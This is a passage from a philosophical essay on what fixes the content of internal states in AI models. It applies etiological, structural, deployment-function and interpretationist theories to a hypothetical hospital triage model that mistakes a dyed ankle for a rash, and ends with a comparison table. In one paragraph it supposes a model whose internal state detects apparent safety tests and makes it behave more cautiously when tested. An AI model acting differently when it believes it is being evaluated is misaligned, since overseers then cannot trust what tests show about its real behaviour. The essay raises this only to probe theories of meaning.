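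The theory looks promising for functionalists. A disposition to learn from mistakes belongs to a system's present organisation, and Swampman has the same disposition as Davidson. But the theory could still depend on history in two ways. Buckner assumes that the sensory states against which a learner checks its predictions already have simple contents, which come from evolution or conditioning. Perhaps he doesn't need this assumption, since a predicted input can differ from an actual one whatever either represents. He also requires the learning to function properly, and an etiological theorist will ask what makes it proper. Without that requirement, a brain disease that gradually led someone to class decoys with ducks would seem to change what he meant by "duck". Buckner's best reply is probably that such changes would make the man's predictions worse, a standard that doesn't mention the past.

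Buckner sets aside systems like AlexNet because the labels in their training data already supply the meanings that the theory is supposed to explain. Pretraining fits his theory better because the text itself shows whether a prediction was right, without anyone labeling it. Whether R would come to distinguish rashes from dye depends on what people write. If every story about a red patch continued the same way, training would not push R to exclude dye. But sometimes the writer later says that the red washed off, and a model that had predicted weeks of treatment with ointment could learn from that error.

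The hospital's model, however, has stopped learning. Buckner's phrase "if it is revised at all" suggests asking what would happen if training resumed, but the answer may depend on whether the model was trained on medical records or detective stories. Until someone specifies the training data, the theory may not give R a definite content.

### Maps inside a model

Some philosophers base content on structural similarity, one of the relations Shea's theory allows. In the rat's cognitive map, for example, cells that respond to neighbouring places tend to be active together, so the pattern of activity matches the layout of the places. Whether the two match now does not depend on how the match came about.

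In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Iwan Williams argues that a structural match between a system's states and things in the world isn't enough for representation, because such matches are too common. Distances between states of a frog's brain could, by chance, match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Williams therefore requires the system to exploit the match. Its processing must respond to the relations among its own states, and its success must depend on how well those relations match the relations among things in the world. Asteroids don't affect whether a frog catches prey, so its brain doesn't represent them.

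Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, similarly warn about the claim that large AI models are converging on a single picture of reality. The claim is based on evidence that the internal states of different models become more alike as the models grow. But Gröger and colleagues proved in 2026 that chance correlations also increase with model size, and when they corrected for this, many of the reported similarities disappeared.

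Some evidence suggests that language models respond to relations among their own states. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that a model answered "Warsaw" to a question about Poland after adding a particular vector to its activity. When they added the same vector in other contexts, "China" became "Beijing" and "Somalia" became "Mogadishu", although the vector had no effect in 37 per cent of cases.

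Success is harder to define. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone noticed. A model that kept answering "Warsaw" would be wrong about Poland but right about what people were likely to write. Williams follows Shea in using the history of training to choose between these standards of success. On this theory, the match is a present fact, but whether it is useful depends on history.

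A pretrained model might still represent the world as a means of predicting text, and Williams proposes an experiment to find out. Word statistics sometimes differ from the facts. For example, people may well mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, the capital. Researchers could adjust a model's internal map to fit either the facts or the word statistics more closely, and see which change improved its predictions. In 2023 Chen and colleagues did part of this. They shifted two models' internal states for cities away from the correct coordinates, and the models became worse at naming the countries. But they didn't compare this with a map based on word statistics, and they scored the answers by their truth, although the models were trained only to predict text.

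The same experiment could show whether R belongs to a map of skin conditions or of the ways people describe them. In the first case, R is wrong about the man's ankle. The model's reply still counts as a success because a nurse would probably have written the same thing, though a hospital would find that a strange standard for a triage system.

### Functions from use

Williams has since proposed a standard that fits the hospital's purposes. The programme of ESPP (2026), a conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, lists *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* under his name. Metasemantics is the study of what gives something its meaning. Williams starts from the idea that AI systems are artefacts, which people make and use for their own ends.

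A system has the deployment function of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that thing. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) describes how philosophers disagree about whether an artefact's function depends on its designers, its users, its role in a larger system or its history. Williams holds that the intentions of either designers or users are enough to give it a function. The hospital's model therefore has the function of sorting patients, although nobody trained it to do so. Butlin would call this a merely expedient function, and he denied that such functions fix content.

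A component then gets its function from what it contributes to the function of the whole system. In R's case:

1. The hospital uses the model to decide how soon patients need to see a doctor.
2. R contributes to this by carrying information about whether a patient has a rash.
3. So R has the function of carrying that information.
4. When R is active and the patient has no rash, R misrepresents his condition.

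Hurshman argued in 2024 that the components of opaque networks can't get functions from anyone's intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about those components. The engineer who wired the robot bird knew what each wire was for, but nobody at the hospital knows that R exists.

Williams replies with the example of Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans wanted durable concrete but could not have conceived of these structures. Williams still thinks the minerals had the function of forming them, because that was how they contributed to what the Romans wanted. In the same way, the hospital's purpose for the whole model can give R a function even if nobody has a belief about R.

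This answers Hurshman well, but it makes functions rather easy to acquire. Suppose a bolt in a bridge rusts and, by luck, the rust grips it more firmly than its thread ever did. The rust now contributes to what the engineers wanted, so on Williams's definition holding the bolt would seem to be the rust's function. Many people would call this a happy accident, and etiological theories were attractive partly because they distinguish functions from such accidents.

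Williams sets three requirements for a theory of functions in AI. It should allow components to malfunction, allow states to misrepresent, and suit the explanations researchers want to give. Like Millikan, he thinks causal-role functions fail the first requirement. Deployment functions do better, since the hospital's purpose makes sorting patients what the model is supposed to do.

That works for occasional errors such as the one about the ankle, but less well for a component that has never done its job. A fault in one hospital's download, for example, might leave it with an R that doesn't respond to rashes at all. This R makes no contribution to triage, so on a literal reading it has no function to fail at. Williams speaks of a component's "characteristic" contribution, and he could say that R characteristically tracks rashes because it does so in every other copy of the model. But the faulty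 state presumably counts as a case of R because engineers copied it from the same original, which is a fact about its history.

Williams thinks that etiological functions meet the first two requirements but not the third. Researchers who study a model's internals usually want to predict its failures and improve its performance at the tasks people now use it for, which may differ from what training favoured. An engineer who wants to know why the model misses some rashes needs a standard that comes from triage.

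However, researchers also look for states that nobody wanted. The model might have another state that becomes active when a message looks like part of a safety test, and that makes the model behave more cautiously. Because this state doesn't help sort patients, it has no deployment function and therefore, on this account, no content, even though researchers would want to say that it represents the test. An etiological theory could explain its content if training had rewarded caution during tests. Williams could accept both kinds of function, but deployment functions would then supplement etiological ones instead of replacing them.

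### Is content from users too weak for a mind?

Content that depends on users' purposes looks like derived content. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) gives the example of the bent metal strip in a thermostat, which measures temperature for us but would seem to lose that function if we used the thermostat for something else.

R appears to be in the same position as the strip. Suppose that every evening the hospital lends its model to a television company, which uses it to write scenes for a medical drama. The same words activate R in the same way, but there is no patient, and R's job is now to keep the plot consistent. On Williams's theory, R's content changes each evening although nothing in the model does. If so, it's hard to see how R could be part of the model's own belief about a patient's ankle.

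Bea's thoughts about "water" also depend on facts outside her head, as a defender might point out, but those facts concern her own dealings with the liquid, while the purposes that give R its content belong to other people. If a man's employer uses his sneezes to measure the pollen count, the man doesn't thereby acquire a belief about pollen. In a discussion of laws as artefacts, *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) argues that a new use can eventually replace an artefact's original function. If every hospital came to rely on models like this one, R's function might become more stable, but it would still depend on the hospitals.

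*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (Wu, 2026) describes a richer kind of representation, in which the system's own organisation, not just an observer, must register a failure. If only a nurse notices that the red is dye, R's failure doesn't meet this condition. If the man says that the colour washed off and the model withdraws its advice, perhaps it does. But then the model's ability to correct itself would be what matters, and it would have that ability whatever the hospital wanted.

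Dennett would reply that our own content is derived too, since we are survival machines for our genes. If he is right, being derived can't disqualify R. But the functions that evolution gave our brains don't change when someone signs a contract, so our beliefs have a stability that R's content lacks.

There is a further problem for functionalists, who hold that a person and a machine can have the same belief. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), by Cappelen and Dever, recommends taking theories of human content and removing whatever is peculiar to humans, which leaves open a single theory for people and machines. *Alien Contents and Alien Metasemantics* explores the idea that AI systems need a fundamentally different theory, and deployment functions are a step in that direction. If a nurse's state is about the man's ankle because of how she learned, and R is about it because of what the nurse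 wants the model for, it isn't obvious that they are the same kind of state. Williams aims to make sense of research on AI models, and derived content may be all he needs for that, but it doesn't give the model a mind.

### Content in the eye of the interpreter

Interpretationists ask what would best explain the model's behaviour as a whole. An interpreter starts by assuming that the system is mostly right and fairly reasonable, and attributes a mistake when that makes better sense of what it does. Suppose the model offers the man an appointment, asks whether the patch itches, and cancels the appointment when he says it came off in the bath. The natural explanation is that the model believed he had a rash and changed its mind. Someone who knew nothing about the model's training could give that explanation, and it would apply equally well to a chance duplicate.

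Some interpretationists would disagree about the duplicate. Davidson, for example, denied that Swampman had thoughts. So interpretationism avoids a condition on history only in versions like Dennett's, which focus on predicting behaviour.

Walmsley remarks in *AI and the Value of Transparency* that we are happy to treat technology in Dennett's way as long as it functions correctly. But a theory of error has to deal with technology that malfunctions. If the model responds to the same message first with an ambulance and then with a cup of tea, we could attribute two strange beliefs to it or none. Dennett would advise giving up talk of beliefs when it stops helping us predict what the model will do.

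Frances Egan goes further and treats content as something theorists project onto a system to explain it. Wu objects that we would still need to know what makes a system eligible for this treatment, since someone could describe a stone as wanting to stay where it is. Dennett can answer that this description predicts nothing that physics doesn't predict just as easily, whereas talk of beliefs helps a nurse working with the model.

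The drawback of this answer is that when two interpretations are equally good, no further fact decides between them. "It thinks he has a rash" and "it is writing what a good nurse would write" might predict the same replies in every conversation. There would then be no fact about whether the model had made a mistake about the ankle or had only written a plausible reply.

### The dyed ankle on each theory

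The table shows what each theory implies about R when the man with the dyed ankle sends his message. The last column covers a duplicate of the model that formed by chance and that the hospital uses in the same way.

| Theory | What sets the standard | Is R wrong about the ankle? | Same verdict for a chance duplicate? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Etiological theories | What training favoured R for | Only if training favoured R for tracking rashes themselves | No |
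| Causal-role functions | The capacity that someone chooses to analyse | Relative to some analyses | Yes |
| Organisational functions | What keeps the system going | No, because R has no function of this kind | Yes |
| Modal functions | What would increase fitness | Unclear, because the model has no obvious fitness | Yes |
| Forward-looking content | Where further learning would lead | If the model would learn to tell dye from rashes | Probably |
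| Structural correspondence, with success set by training | What training rewarded | If the model relies on a map of skin conditions | No |
| Deployment functions | What people use the model for | Yes | Yes |
| Interpretationism, in Dennett's version | What best predicts behaviour | If talk of false belief predicts best | Yes |

Only deployment functions give an unqualified yes, and they do so because of what the hospital wants. The verdicts would change if the hospital trained the model further on whether its patients turned out to need treatment. Dye and rashes would then lead to different rewards, so training could favour an R that distinguished them. On an etiological theory, the case that R is about rashes would be much stronger, and the structural theory would count true diagnoses as successes. If the model kept learning from its patients, R's forward-looking content would probably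 be about rashes too. An organisational theorist would still say that R had no function of its own, because the model would be no more responsible for its own survival than before.
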